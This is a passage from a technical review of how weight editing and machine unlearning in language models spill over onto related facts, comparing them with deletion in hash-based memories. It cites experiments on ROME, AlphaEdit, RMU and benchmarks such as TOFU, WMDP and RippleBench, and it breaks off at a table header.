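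On GPT-J, five editing methods made an average of 62.5 per cent of the wanted changes and lost an average of 64.7 per cent of the facts that should have been preserved. The denominator of the second figure includes any facts that GPT-J never knew, so the loss among known facts was at least as high. Both rates come from applying one edit at a time, so accumulated damage can't explain them.

AlphaEdit, which is designed to protect existing facts, had the highest negative rate of the five editors, losing 71.2 per cent of the facts it should have preserved. This is less surprising if many of those facts concern the edited subject, because a projection can't separate two facts that use the same key. GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts, did best on both measures. It made 68.2 per cent of the wanted changes and lost 54.5 per cent of the facts it should have preserved.

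Huang and colleagues then divided the edits into thirds according to three measurements, all taken before editing:

| Measurement | Wanted changes | Preserved facts lost |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the keys of the edited fact and its neighbours | Most frequent at moderate similarity | More frequent at higher similarity |
| Cosine between their gradients in the edited layer | More frequent at higher similarity for most editors | Only weakly related |
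| Density of the preserved facts' keys | No comparable gain | More frequent at higher density |

The first row supports similarity-preserving hashing. Close keys help wanted changes only up to a point, perhaps because facts with nearly the same key may need different new values. For example, one push can't change both DiCaprio's language to "Arabic" and his currency to "Syrian pound".

Density gave the clearest signal of lost facts, but how to interpret it is less certain. It measures how close the preserved keys are to one another, whereas the overlap formula for ROME depends on how close each preserved key is to the edited key. Preserved facts about the edited subject would have keys close both to one another and to the edited key, so density may partly be a proxy for overlap with the edit.

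All of these patterns are correlations. A test of the study's own editor comes closer to an experiment. The editor limits the size of an edit more strictly when the edited key lies close to a preserved one, and without this limit, Llama 3 8B's relation specificity score fell from 72.4 to 56.1 per cent. However, removing the limit allows larger edits everywhere, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of overlapping keys.

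### Why keys and gradients give different answers

The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. Both find that gradient similarity is associated with wanted changes but predicts unwanted ones poorly. The later study adds a link between unwanted changes and keys. The explanation that follows is an interpretation that neither study tested.

For the edited matrix and a single token position, the gradient of a fact's log-probability is an outer product gkᵀ. Here k is the fact's key, and g is the direction in which a change to its value would raise the log-probability fastest. The cosine between the gradients of facts i and j is therefore

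cos(gᵢ, gⱼ) · cos(kᵢ, kⱼ)

The first factor indicates whether the same change in value would help both answers. The second is the similarity between keys, which indicates how much of the edit reaches the other fact. DiCaprio's place of birth may have almost the same key as his citizenship but depend on a different direction in the value. The second factor is then near 1 and the first is near 0, so the gradient similarity is near 0 even though nearly the whole edit reaches his place of birth.

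A gradient similarity of zero rules out harm only if the edit is very small. ROME's edits are often large enough to make the new answer almost certain, and an edit of that size can change another answer even if its initial direction is orthogonal to that answer's gradient. GradSim also compares gradients across all the model's weights, most of which ROME never changes.

The choice of outcome measure matters too. A signed change in log-probability can be positive for one preserved fact and negative for another, and the two cancel in a correlation. A flipped answer counts as damage in either direction, but a preserved answer with a wide margin can lose a lot of probability without flipping.

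*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the point about signs. Baser and colleagues measured the absolute change in facts the editor had not targeted, across three models and five editors, and GradSim did predict this disturbance, with rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.69. Cosines between hidden vectors at the subject's last token predicted it better, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.92. But the researchers chose their 1,000 pairs of facts per model to cover a wide range of disturbance, which tends to raise correlations. Their layer-by-layer analysis of what should be the same pairs also gives lower values for Llama 3 (0.62 to 0.71) than the main results do (0.80 to 0.88).

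Facts changed little when their cosine similarity to the edited fact was below about 0.7, and increasingly above it. Baser and colleagues suspect a geometric boundary at 45 degrees. A simpler explanation may be the whitening in ROME-style edits. Most pairs of facts had cosines between 0.2 and 0.6, and much of that similarity may come from directions that nearly all hidden vectors share. Whitening reduces the weight of those directions, so only unusually close pairs would still overlap.

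High similarity between two facts didn't guarantee that editing one would damage the other. In GPT-2 XL, the facts about the capitals of Denmark and Sweden had a similarity of 0.88, but editing Denmark's capital to London changed the log-probability of "Stockholm" by only 0.07. Similar facts could also concern different subjects. One cluster in GPT-J contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 88 per cent of its links joined facts about different subjects.

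Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, also reported that edits mainly affect facts with similar embeddings, but their results for repeated ROME edits don't show this. After 50 edits to scattered facts, perplexity rose by about the same amount for facts one step from the edited facts in a graph of similar facts, facts two steps away and unconnected facts (981, 1,002 and 995). The damage was probably general by then, as one would expect if a few faulty edits had ruined the model.

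### Why consequences fail to update

If an edited model still gives the dollar as the currency of DiCaprio's country, the hash model's explanation is that the edit didn't change the separate slot for that consequence. But the language model might instead answer in two steps, with the second step in layers that the edit didn't change. If every consequence has its own slot, the order of the steps shouldn't matter. But if only an early lookup can use an early-layer edit, the edit should work when the edited fact is looked up first, as in the currency question, and fail when it is looked up second, as in the question about the lead actor in *The Revenant*.

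An edited model's accuracy on two-step questions depends heavily on whether the edited fact is the first step or the second. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) edited GPT-J with PMET, a relative of MEMIT, in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*. The edited model answered 64.3 per cent of questions correctly when the edited fact was the first step, and 2.9 per cent when it was the second. The unedited model had scored 50.6 and 41.7 per cent respectively.

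To find out why, they traced how the unedited model answers a question such as "What is the capital city of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship?" At the last token of the question, information about the unnamed subject, Spain, peaked in layers 15 to 17, and the answer followed in layers 21 to 24. Suppressing information about Spain in the outputs of MLP layers 17 to 21 weakened the answer. The model therefore seems to retrieve Spain's capital in deeper layers than it would if the question named Spain.

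*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) provides similar evidence from another model, GPT-2 Large. It traced 100 two-step questions through the model and found a separate group of active MLP layers, 17 to 22, after the early layers that retrieve single facts. The tracing shows which layers contribute to the answer, but not what they store.

The layer where an edit is made affects which step of a multi-hop question it helps to answer. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied ROME to different layers of GPT-J. With edits in layer 5, the model answered 28.3 per cent of questions correctly when the edited fact came first and 3.9 per cent when it came second. With edits in layer 20, the figures were 3.3 and 10.0 per cent.

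Edits to late layers were also sensitive to wording. The cosine similarity between a subject's keys in the original and rephrased prompts fell from about 0.80 in layer 5 to 0.50 in layer 25. Over roughly the same layers, edits carried over less and less well to rephrased questions, as the hash model predicts.

He and colleagues then wrote each fact into six layers at once, which raised accuracy from 3.9 to 39.8 per cent when the edited fact came second. But the score for neighbouring facts on CounterFact fell from 76.3 to 17.0 per cent. When the edited fact comes second, the edited answer is the right answer, so a model that repeats it everywhere also scores well. Repetition doesn't help when the edited fact comes first, and accuracy in these cases fell from 28.3 to 23.3 per cent. Ruling out the edited answer in these cases raised the number of correct answers from 23 to 52.

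Zhang and colleagues tested the effects of layer and key separately. Their method adds a second edit in deeper layers, using a two-step prompt so that the key matches the later lookup. On a subset of their questions, this raised accuracy from 15.9 to 28.4 per cent. Accuracy was only 17.7 per cent with the ordinary prompt in the deeper layers and 15.1 per cent with the two-step prompt in the early layers, so the edit needs both the right layer and the right key. In a sense, the fact does have a separate slot after all, since the model holds a second copy of it in deeper layers, with its own address.

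The failures that remain when the edited fact comes first need another explanation. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) tested 213 such questions on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. After LoRA fine-tuning, the models recalled the new fact at least 97 per cent of the time, and the original models had answered 86 to 91 per cent of the second steps correctly. Yet the edited models answered only 30 per cent of the two-step questions correctly, compared with 51 to 54 per cent for the original models with the original facts.

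Shi examined the hidden vector at the point where the question has just described the intermediate answer, for instance after "the country DiCaprio is a citizen of", and found that fine-tuning had barely moved it. In a late layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the vector was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 38 per cent of questions, up from 23 per cent before the edit. The model could output the new answer without representing it at the position the second step uses. Between 25 and 56 per cent of the wrong answers were the edited answer, the same over-ripple error that Qin and colleagues described.

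Shi then replaced that vector with the one the original model produces when it reads the new entity's name in a neutral sentence. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on fill-in versions of the questions rose from 21–28 per cent, depending on the training method, to about 55 per cent. Inserting the vector for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20 per cent. The second lookup still worked, so storing the consequence separately can't be the main cause of failure here.

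AlphaEdit, which Shi also tested, is closer to the memory picture because it changes early MLP layers under the subject's key. When the edited fact came first, the edited models answered 46 to 53 per cent of the questions, nearly as many as the original models did with their own facts. When the models first had to work out who the edited subject was, they answered only 2 to 12 per cent. AlphaEdit also preserved 93 to 99 per cent of the facts tested about other subjects. An edit stored under one name's key should behave this way, leaving facts about other subjects unchanged and having no effect until that key comes up.

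An edit can propagate better without causing more damage. Shi's training method, LEGIBLE, moves the intermediate vector to where the new entity belongs and holds the vectors of a few other subjects in place. On the compositionality I questions of RippleEdits, it scored 63, 49 and 56 per cent in the three models, compared with 29 to 31 per cent for CaKE, a method that trains on written reasoning examples. In Qwen2.5-7B, it also preserved 66 per cent of facts with the same relation, compared with 39 per cent for CaKE. Without the step that holds other subjects in place, LEGIBLE preserved fewer of these facts than CaKE.

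Both accounts predict that an edit to DiCaprio in the early layers will fail on the question about *The Revenant*, so that failure can't distinguish them. One could test them by taking the vector that represents DiCaprio late in the computation and feeding it back into the edited early layers. Shi reports that Biran and colleagues restored two-step answers in unedited models with a similar procedure in 2024. If the edited model answered "Syria" after this step, the original lookup came too late. If it still answered "United States", the vector must produce a different key from the one that DiCaprio's name produces.

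## What deletion does to a shared memory

Unlike an edit, a deletion should leave a memory as if the item had never been stored. Some hash-based memories allow exactly this even though items share every cell, while in others deleting one item destroys several more. The result depends on whether the program that deletes an item can determine what the item originally added.

### Clearing bits in a Bloom filter

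Suppose a program deletes an item from a Bloom filter of m bits by resetting the item's k bits to 0. The filter then also loses every other item that uses one of those bits. Each of another item's k bits falls on a cleared position with probability k/m, so the filter loses that item with probability about k²/m. If it holds n items, the expected number lost is about

nk²/m

With the best number of hash functions, k = (m/n) ln 2, each deletion destroys k ln 2 other items on average. The false-positive rate ε is then (1/2)^k, so k ln 2 equals ln(1/ε). At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, each deletion destroys about 4.6 other items, whether the filter holds a thousand items or a billion. Making the filter more accurate increases the loss, to about 9.2 items at a rate of 0.01 per cent.

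Repeated deletions soon empty the filter. If a program deletes a fraction x of the items in this way, each remaining item survives with probability ε^x. In the 1 per cent filter, deleting 1 per cent of the items also removes about 4.5 per cent of the rest, and deleting 10 per cent removes 37 per cent of the rest.

These formulas are a short calculation, not a published result, but simulations in *Retouched Bloom Filters*, by Donnet, Baynat and Friedman, test the main step. They cleared bits for a different purpose, to remove false positives that cause trouble in a network application. Clearing any one of an item's bits makes the filter answer no for that item. Their filter had 100,000 bits, five hash functions and 10,000 stored items. Their formula for clearing 188 of the filter's 1s at random predicts a loss of about 237 stored items. When they cleared one bit for each of 188 false positives,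 the filter lost 231 stored items.

The loss exceeds 188 because an item that was never stored has set no bits, so every 1 at its positions belongs to at least one stored item. Clearing one of those bits to remove a false positive therefore destroys at least one stored item, unless earlier deletions have already destroyed all the items that used that bit. Donnet and colleagues reduced the loss from 231 to 183 by choosing the bit that the fewest stored items used. Removing all of the roughly 18,800 false positives with randomly chosen bits destroyed 7,367 of the 10,000 stored items.

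An item that is actually in the filter can be deleted without harming any other item if it has a bit that no other item uses. At the best k, each of its bits has an even chance of being shared, so the probability that all k are shared is (1/2)^k, which is again the false-positive rate ε. In a filter where that rate is 1 per cent, 99 per cent of items therefore have at least one unshared bit and can be deleted by clearing only that bit. However, an ordinary Bloom filter does not record which bits are unshared.

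In *The Deletable Bloom filter*, Rothenberg, Macapuna and colleagues (2010) add a rough record of where collisions occur. They divide the array into regions and mark a region when a new item hits a bit in it that is already 1. A deletion then clears only bits in unmarked regions. In simulations with 22 stored items and 240 bits, a tenth of them used for the record, about 80 per cent of the items were safe to delete, compared with the 90 per cent their theory predicted.

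A counting Bloom filter, which *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) credits to Fan and colleagues, has a counter in place of each bit. Adding an item raises its counters by 1 and deleting it lowers them by 1, so a counter that two items share stays above 0 when one of them is deleted. Four bits per counter are enough in practice, since the probability that any of m counters overflows is at most 1.37 × 10⁻¹⁵ times m. Using four times the memory thus cuts the expected loss from 4.6 items to practically none. But the program has to delete only items that it stored. If it deletes a false positive, it lowers counters that belong to other items and may lose those items.

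### Subtracting what an item added

In Count-Min and Count Sketches, subtracting an amount from the counters exactly undoes its addition. Deleting an item therefore leaves the memory as if the item had never been added, and the readings of other items usually improve because the item no longer interferes with them.

*Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (2022) calls this property history independence. A data structure is history independent if any two sequences of operations that produce the same logical contents also produce the same distribution of memory states. A linear sketch with fixed hash functions meets this definition because a sum doesn't depend on the order of additions and subtractions.

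The linear associative memory works the same way because it is also a plain sum. In the earlier example with three landmarks, a program that still has the Prado's key and value can subtract their outer product. A program without the original value might remove everything the memory returns for the Prado's key, so that all of the Prado's scores drop to zero.

| Key | Scores for Paris, Rome, Madrid before deletion | After subtracting the Prado's contribution | After blanking the Prado's key |
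|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 1, 0, 0.6 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.64, −0.48, 0 |
| Colosseum | 0, 1, 0.8 | 0, 1, 0 | −0.48, 0.36, 0 |
| Prado | 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.6, 0.8, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Subtraction improves recall of the other two landmarks. Blanking the Prado's key lowers the Colosseum's score for Rome from 1 to 0.36, because it also removes the cross-talk from the Colosseum that was part of what the memory returned for the Prado. The two methods differ more in a larger memory. With a million facts and random keys of length 16,384, cross-talk makes up most of what a lookup returns, and blanking one key changes the matrix about 7.9 times as much as subtracting one fact.

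After the correct subtraction, the memory now returns Rome for the Prado, because the Prado's key is close to the Colosseum's. A memory that had never stored the Prado would also return Rome. A perfect deletion therefore doesn't have to result in no answer, or even a low score.

Sharing cells is harmless in all these cases if the program can subtract exactly what it added. This gets harder when the size of a write depends on what the memory already contains. *SF-sketch* (2017) describes a compact sketch in which adding an item raises only some of its counters, depending on their current state. To delete the item later, the program would have to remember which counters it raised. The paper's solution is to keep an ordinary Count-Min Sketch alongside the compact one.

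### How training mixes contributions

Every step of gradient training depends on the current weights, so training a network resembles the compact sketch more than the Count-Min Sketch. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway to a target. Example A has a target of 1 and moves the weight to 0.5. Example B has a target of 2 and moves it by another 0.75, to 1.25. Subtracting A's step leaves 0.75, but training on B alone would have given 1. B's step was smaller because A had already moved the weight closer to B's target.

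Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh tried this subtraction on image classifiers in *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (2020). They recorded the weight changes from each training batch and later subtracted the changes made by batches that contained the data to delete. They point out that the result differs from a model that never saw the data, for the reason just given. The difference was small when few batches were affected, but when many were, the network needed further training to recover. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) adds that the method does more harm when batches are large. This is expected, since subtracting a batch's changes also removes what its other examples contributed.

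### Why retraining is the reference

Even if no record of a contribution exists, researchers can ask what the model would have been like without it. They therefore compare an unlearned model with one retrained from scratch on the remaining data. Comparing it with the original model would count some proper consequences of deletion as damage. These consequences can be large. In one experiment in *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026), an image classifier retrained without half of its pictures of couches recognised 49.6 per cent of new couches, and one retrained without 90 per cent of them recognised 17.8 per cent. If an unlearning method causes the same drop, that drop should not be counted as damage.

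For a linear model fitted by least squares, a standard formula gives the effect of retraining exactly. Let the rows of X be the feature vectors of the training examples, which play the part of keys, and let e be the model's error on the deleted example f. Retraining without f changes the prediction for another example q by

h(q,f) e / (1 − h(f,f)), with h(q,f) = x_qᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x_f

Dolgova and Stich use this identity in a proof. Dividing the change for q by the change for f gives h(q,f)/h(f,f), which is the whitened overlap from ROME. In a linear layer fitted by least squares, exact deletion is therefore the same as a ROME-style edit whose new value is what the retrained model would have predicted. An editor could compute the direction of the update from the keys alone, but it lacks the right new value.

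Retraining is a less clear standard when a model goes through several stages of training, as language models do. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) study methods that use only gradients from the forget set. They prove that if two linear models learn the same two data sets in opposite orders, gradient ascent makes their predictions diverge exponentially with the number of steps. After enough steps, at most one of them can be close to any given retrained model. The theorem is most informative about long runs, but Yu and colleagues also found that training order mattered in language models within one pass over the forget set. A linear sketch, by contrast, does not depend on the order in which data were added.

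### Damage near the deleted examples

Gradient ascent reverses the usual training step, so that each step makes the error on the deleted example larger. In linear regression with step size η, every step multiplies this error by 1 + 2η‖x_f‖². The prediction for another example q changes by ⟨x_q, x_f⟩/‖x_f‖² times as much as the prediction for f, where ⟨x_q, x_f⟩ is the dot product of their features. Dolgova and Stich prove that after T steps, the expected squared error on a retained example exceeds that of the retrained model by

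⟨x_q, x_f⟩² · c · σ², with c = [((1 + 2η‖x_f‖²)^T − 1) / ‖x_f‖²]²

plus a remainder that vanishes as the data set grows. Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the data, and c is the same for every retained example. Retraining itself hardly appears in the result, because removing one example from a large set changes the fit very little. Almost everything that gradient ascent does to other examples is damage.

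Suppose all feature vectors have length 1 and η is 0.05. After ten steps, a retained example at 18 degrees from the deleted one has an excess error of 2.3σ², and one at 72 degrees has 0.24σ². Ten more steps multiply both figures by about 13, so the example at 72 degrees then has a larger excess error than the one at 18 degrees had after the first ten. As with editing, the overlap determines how the damage is distributed, but the total depends on how far the method moves the weights.

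Another common method keeps training on the deleted examples but gives them random labels. Dolgova and Stich analyse this method for logistic regression with at least as many features as examples. They assume that the original and retrained models give the retained examples identical scores, so any change in those scores is damage. Part of the change comes from weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. The rest depends on the retained example's projection onto the span of the deleted examples, which is the part of its feature vector that can be written as a weighted sum of theirs.

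When only one example is deleted, the share of a retained example's squared length that lies in the span of the deleted examples is the ordinary overlap between the two. When many are deleted, a retained example can be at risk without being close to any one of them. If ten deleted examples are at right angles to one another and a retained example is 72 degrees from each, their span contains about 95 per cent of the retained example's squared length. If the features are random vectors in d dimensions, the span of m deleted examples contains, on average, m/d of every other example's squared length.

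For keys of length 1, the results compare with the cross-talk in a linear memory as follows.

| Operation | Share of the change at item f that reaches item q | Size of the change at item f |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a stored fact from a linear memory | Overlap of the two keys | The value originally added |
| Gradient ascent in linear regression | Overlap of the two keys | Grows exponentially with the number of steps |
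| Random labels in logistic regression | Overlap, or for many deleted items the projection onto their span | Depends on how long training continues |
| Retraining a least-squares model | Whitened overlap | The change implied by the remaining data |

The first two rows have the same overlap, but subtraction removes interference that the deleted fact had caused, while gradient ascent adds new interference. A researcher who knows only the keys can therefore tell which predictions will change, but not whether they will improve.

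Many unlearning methods also train on retained data to repair the damage. Dolgova and Stich show that in their setting, training on all retained examples eventually restores the model's outputs on those examples. The model can still be wrong on new examples that have a component in the span of the deleted ones, because the random labels still determine its output for that component. A test that reuses the retained training examples would miss these errors.

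They tested the pattern in image classifiers. After they deleted the digit 9 from a classifier trained on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, the digits closer to 9 in the network's internal representation lost more accuracy compared with retraining. This held whether they used gradient ascent or random labels to delete the 9.

The larger experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and deleted half of the training images of couches. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. Influence unlearning uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how the weights would differ without the deleted images. Fine-tuning continues training on the retained images.

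| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | Deleted couches | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6 | 74.6 | 70.6 | 32.0 |
| Random labels | 94.6 | 88.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 94.1 | 95.2 | 79.0 | 58.6 |
| Local teacher | 99.4 | 97.4 | 53.4 | 43.0 |

After gradient ascent, the network no longer recognised a third of the retained couches, although the first column shows almost no harm. The deleted and retained couches behaved like items in the same cell of a hash table, in that gradient ascent did not separate them. The network recognised deleted couches slightly more often than retained ones, whereas the retrained network recognised retained couches about twice as often as deleted ones.

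Still, most of the damage under gradient ascent was to images other than couches. A retained couch was nearly 30 times as likely to be lost as another retained image, but couches make up only about 0.5 per cent of the retained images, so they account for roughly an eighth of the total loss of accuracy.

The size of the losses on couches is less informative than where they occurred, because Dolgova and Stich tuned each method to forget as much as possible while keeping accuracy on retained couches above 70 per cent. Where no setting managed this, they tuned the method to keep overall accuracy high. Gradient ascent and influence unlearning both ended close to the 70 per cent limit. Retained couches also share a label with the deleted ones, so making the model less likely to answer "couch" would hurt accuracy on them even if their features were not unusually close to those of the deleted couches.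 The digit experiment doesn't have this problem, since the surviving digits have other labels.

The random-label result doesn't quite fit the theory. The method took about as long as fine-tuning, which suggests that it also trained on the retained images. Yet its accuracy on retained couches stayed 11 points below the retrained model's, while its accuracy on new couches matched the retrained model's. The theory for this method predicts the reverse, but only once training has converged, and the experiment stopped after 20 passes.

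The last row is Dolgova and Stich's own method, which tries to supply the missing value. They train a small network on the 1,000 retained images closest to the deleted ones and use its predictions as targets for the deleted images. Overall, this came closest to matching the retrained model on couches. When they trained the small network on random retained images instead, the method forgot too much, and accuracy on the deleted couches fell to 20 per cent, far below the retrained model's 47 per cent. With 90 per cent of the couches deleted, the method still lost 23 points on the few that remained, compared with 66 for gradient ascent and 81 for influence unlearning.

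### When a small step cannot avoid harm

These methods may do more damage than they need to. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, ask when no small change to the weights could have avoided it. Let g_f be the gradient of the average loss on the forget set and g_r the gradient on the retain set. Their measure of difficulty is the dot product

κ = g_r · g_f

They look for a weight change of length at most R that raises the loss on the forget set by at least Q without raising the loss on the retain set, treating both losses as linear over such a short step. No such change exists if and only if κ exceeds

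κ₂ = √(‖g_r‖²‖g_f‖² − Q²‖g_r‖²/R²)

The condition is easier to picture in terms of φ, the angle between g_r and g_f. A step at right angles to g_r leaves the retain loss unchanged. The best such step raises the forget loss by R‖g_f‖ sin φ, compared with R‖g_f‖ for a step straight along g_f. A step that raises the forget loss at half the maximum rate therefore has to cause harm only if the gradients are less than 30 degrees apart. At a tenth of the maximum rate, harm is unavoidable only if they are less than about 6 degrees apart. A method that accepts a slow enough rate can nearly always find a harmless first step.

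For one matrix and one token position, the dot product of two facts' gradients is the key overlap times the value overlap, as it was for ripple effects. The cross-talk term in the margin of a linear memory has the same form. κ averages this product over all pairs of retained and forgotten facts, so key overlap counts only where the edit would also push the retained fact's answer the wrong way.

To test the measure, Chen and colleagues built five forget sets from CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes. The first contained only images of one class, the last was a random sample of all ten, and the others were mixtures of the two. The estimated κ rose almost linearly with the share of random images (correlation 0.99), and every unlearning method they tried worked less well as κ rose. In a language model, κ was also higher when the retain set contained paraphrases of the forget set.

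The condition predicts only the effect of the next step. If a model sits exactly at the minimum of its average training loss, the gradients from the retained and deleted data cancel, so they point in opposite directions and κ is negative. The first small step could then lower the loss on the retained data while raising it on the deleted data, although a full run may do great damage later. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, κ rose as unlearning went on.

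The condition also protects only the average over retained facts. One retained fact with the same gradient as the deleted fact barely changes an average over a million facts, so a step that meets the condition may still destroy that fact. Protecting every fact separately would require a step at right angles to each fact's gradient, and the shortage of free directions that limits AlphaEdit would apply here too.

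Which damage is unavoidable also depends on the goal. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the forget set is identical to the retain set, so raising the loss on one must raise it on the other. But a model retrained on the retain set alone would still learn every deleted example, because each has an exact copy there. If the goal is to match that model, nothing needs to be forgotten, and all the damage would come from the attempt to forget.

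## Collateral damage measured in unlearning experiments

Retraining a large language model without the forget set is rarely practical, so in most experiments researchers compare the unlearned model with the original. Some of the changes they count as damage may therefore be proper consequences of forgetting. The results also depend heavily on which other facts they test.

### Two benchmarks and a common method

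TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) consists of 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. No model can have learned about them in pretraining, so researchers fine-tune a model on the whole set and then try to remove some of the authors. They can also fine-tune a second copy on only the remaining authors, which gives them the reference model that most benchmarks lack. The drawback is that a model may not store facts from a short fine-tuning run in the same way as facts repeated many times in pretraining.

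WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests knowledge that pretrained models already have, using multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The biology part has 1,273 questions. After successful unlearning, a model should score close to chance on these questions but as well as before on a general exam, usually MMLU.

The team behind WMDP also introduced RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which scrambles a model's hidden vectors on dangerous text. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, write its loss as the average over both sets of

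‖h_f − c·u‖² + α‖h_r − h_r⁰‖²

Here h_f is the hidden vector in one chosen layer at a token of the forget text, u is a fixed random direction, and c sets the length of the target. The second term keeps the vectors h_r on retained text close to their original values h_r⁰, and α sets that term's weight.

In the memory picture, RMU writes the same value at thousands of keys. If a retained fact's key overlaps with many of them, the resulting errors all point in the same direction, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of forget tokens rather than its square root. The second loss term has to cancel this error, but it can do so only for keys that resemble those in the retain text, which in the standard set-up comes from general Wikipedia articles.

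A single retain score can hide damage concentrated in one subject. Suppose virology makes up 1 per cent of a general exam, and unlearning cuts a model's accuracy on those questions from 60 to 30 per cent. The overall score falls by only 0.3 percentage points, which most researchers would attribute to noise. A tiny loss on every subject could produce the same drop, so researchers can't use the overall score to tell similarity-preserving hashing from random hashing.

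### How damage falls with distance

RippleBench measures the damage at many distances from the target. It covers any related topic, whereas RippleEdits covers only logical consequences. Rinberg and colleagues used a language model to reduce the WMDP biology questions to 584 topics. For each topic, a search system listed the 1,000 Wikipedia articles with the most similar embeddings (vectors that represent a text's content), and the language model wrote five questions about each article. This produced 352,961 different questions. For example, the articles closest to the 2001 anthrax attacks include one on anthrax weaponisation and one on the bacterium. From about rank 500, most articles are unrelated to the target.

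The team tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, including RMU and Gradient Difference. Accuracy fell most near the target with every method and recovered further away with nearly all of them. It recovered smoothly with ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject. Gradient Difference and TAR, a method designed to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge, did lasting damage at all distances. Earlier tests of the same models on MMLU had found only a small loss.

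The decline in damage with distance fits similarity-preserving hashing. RippleBench can't isolate long-range damage from random collisions, because an article that is far from one target may be close to another. Each question appears at nearly eight distances on average, so some of the apparent long-range damage may be short-range damage from another of the 584 topics.

More surprisingly, the models did much better on questions about a target's immediate neighbours than on the WMDP questions. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap and suggest that unlearning suppresses particular wordings but leaves the underlying concepts largely intact. If close neighbours have similar keys, the gap is hard to explain with a plain vector memory, where most of the change to the target would also affect its neighbours.

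But the gap may partly reflect differences between the questions. The WMDP questions are specialised, while the generated questions come from facts in Wikipedia articles. Crowd workers found the generated questions about equally difficult at all distances, but this doesn't show they are as hard as the WMDP questions. The right answer is also B or C for 82 per cent of the generated questions. A model that had lost the knowledge and always answered C would still score 44 per cent, compared with 25 per cent on a test with evenly spread answers. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this bias doesn't matter because the original and unlearned models see the same questions, but it does matter if unlearning makes a model default to one letter.

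A further difficulty for the explanation based on wording is that, in the set-up Dang and colleagues describe, the model never trains on the exact wording of the WMDP test questions, because the forget set is a separate body of text. The gap is also much smaller when the horizontal axis shows cosine similarity instead of rank, because rank stretches out small differences near the target.

*PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) avoided the problem of mixed distances by unlearning one subject at a time. It sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. With all three methods tested, on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, average damage was greatest for the forgotten passages, smaller for other passages on the same subject, and smallest for passages on other subjects. The table shows Llama's results on a multiple-choice check after gradient ascent.

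| Passages | Perplexity after unlearning, relative to before | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 4.97 times | 61.4 | 52.1 |
| Same subject | 3.49 times | 57.9 | 54.3 |
| Other subjects | 2.31 times | 59.0 | 56.2 |

Accuracy on other subjects fell nearly a third as much as accuracy on the forgotten passages, and almost as much as accuracy on the same subject. This seems far too large a drop for random collisions from an edit at a single key, since two random keys in this model typically overlap by less than 1 per cent. But gradient ascent changes the values of many keys at once, about 5,000 if each of the 50 passages has 100 tokens. If those keys were random vectors with 14,336 entries, their span would contain about 35 per cent of the squared length of any other key, and random collisions alone could spread damage widely. The real share could be higher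 or lower, because common words recur in passages on every subject.

The damage also depended strongly on the method. The other two methods did less damage elsewhere than gradient ascent, but they also caused less forgetting. Gradient ascent raised the perplexity of the forgotten passages almost 13-fold in Qwen, while the other two raised it by at most 65 per cent in either model. Gradient ascent had no retain set to limit its effects, so its results show the damage without that protection.

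Su and colleagues could partly predict the damage before unlearning. The best single predictor was the distance between the average embeddings of the forgotten and tested passages. Ranking pairs by this distance alone gave a correlation with the observed damage of 0.35 to 0.60 in Llama, depending on the method. When features such as text length and vocabulary were added, the range was 0.54 to 0.59. Elsewhere the paper reports correlations of up to 0.93 for what appears to be the same test, so the strength of the prediction is uncertain. The embeddings also came from a separate, much smaller model, not from the keys of the model undergoing unlearning.

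*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) introduced a benchmark in March that measures distance differently, by the number of links between two entities. Its facts come from Wikidata and other sources. If the target is Einstein's Nobel Prize, a retained fact might be Einstein's place of birth, provided that the prize and the place are more than three links apart, so that the model can't simply infer the forgotten fact from the retained one.

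But both facts have the same subject, so in the memory picture they have nearly the same key, however far apart the prize and the place are in the graph. An editor such as AlphaEdit, which stores changes under the subject's key, should damage the retained facts in GONE, while a method that uses the whole question is more likely to leave them intact. The table compares two existing methods with NEDS, which Dahal and colleagues propose. NPO (Negative Preference Optimization) is a gentler form of gradient ascent, and NEDS combines NPO with training on closely related facts. The forgetting score is 1 when nothing of the right answer remains, and the retain score is 1 when the model reproduces the right answer in full.

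| Method | Llama 3 8B: forgetting | Llama 3 8B: retained facts | Mistral 7B: forgetting | Mistral 7B: retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
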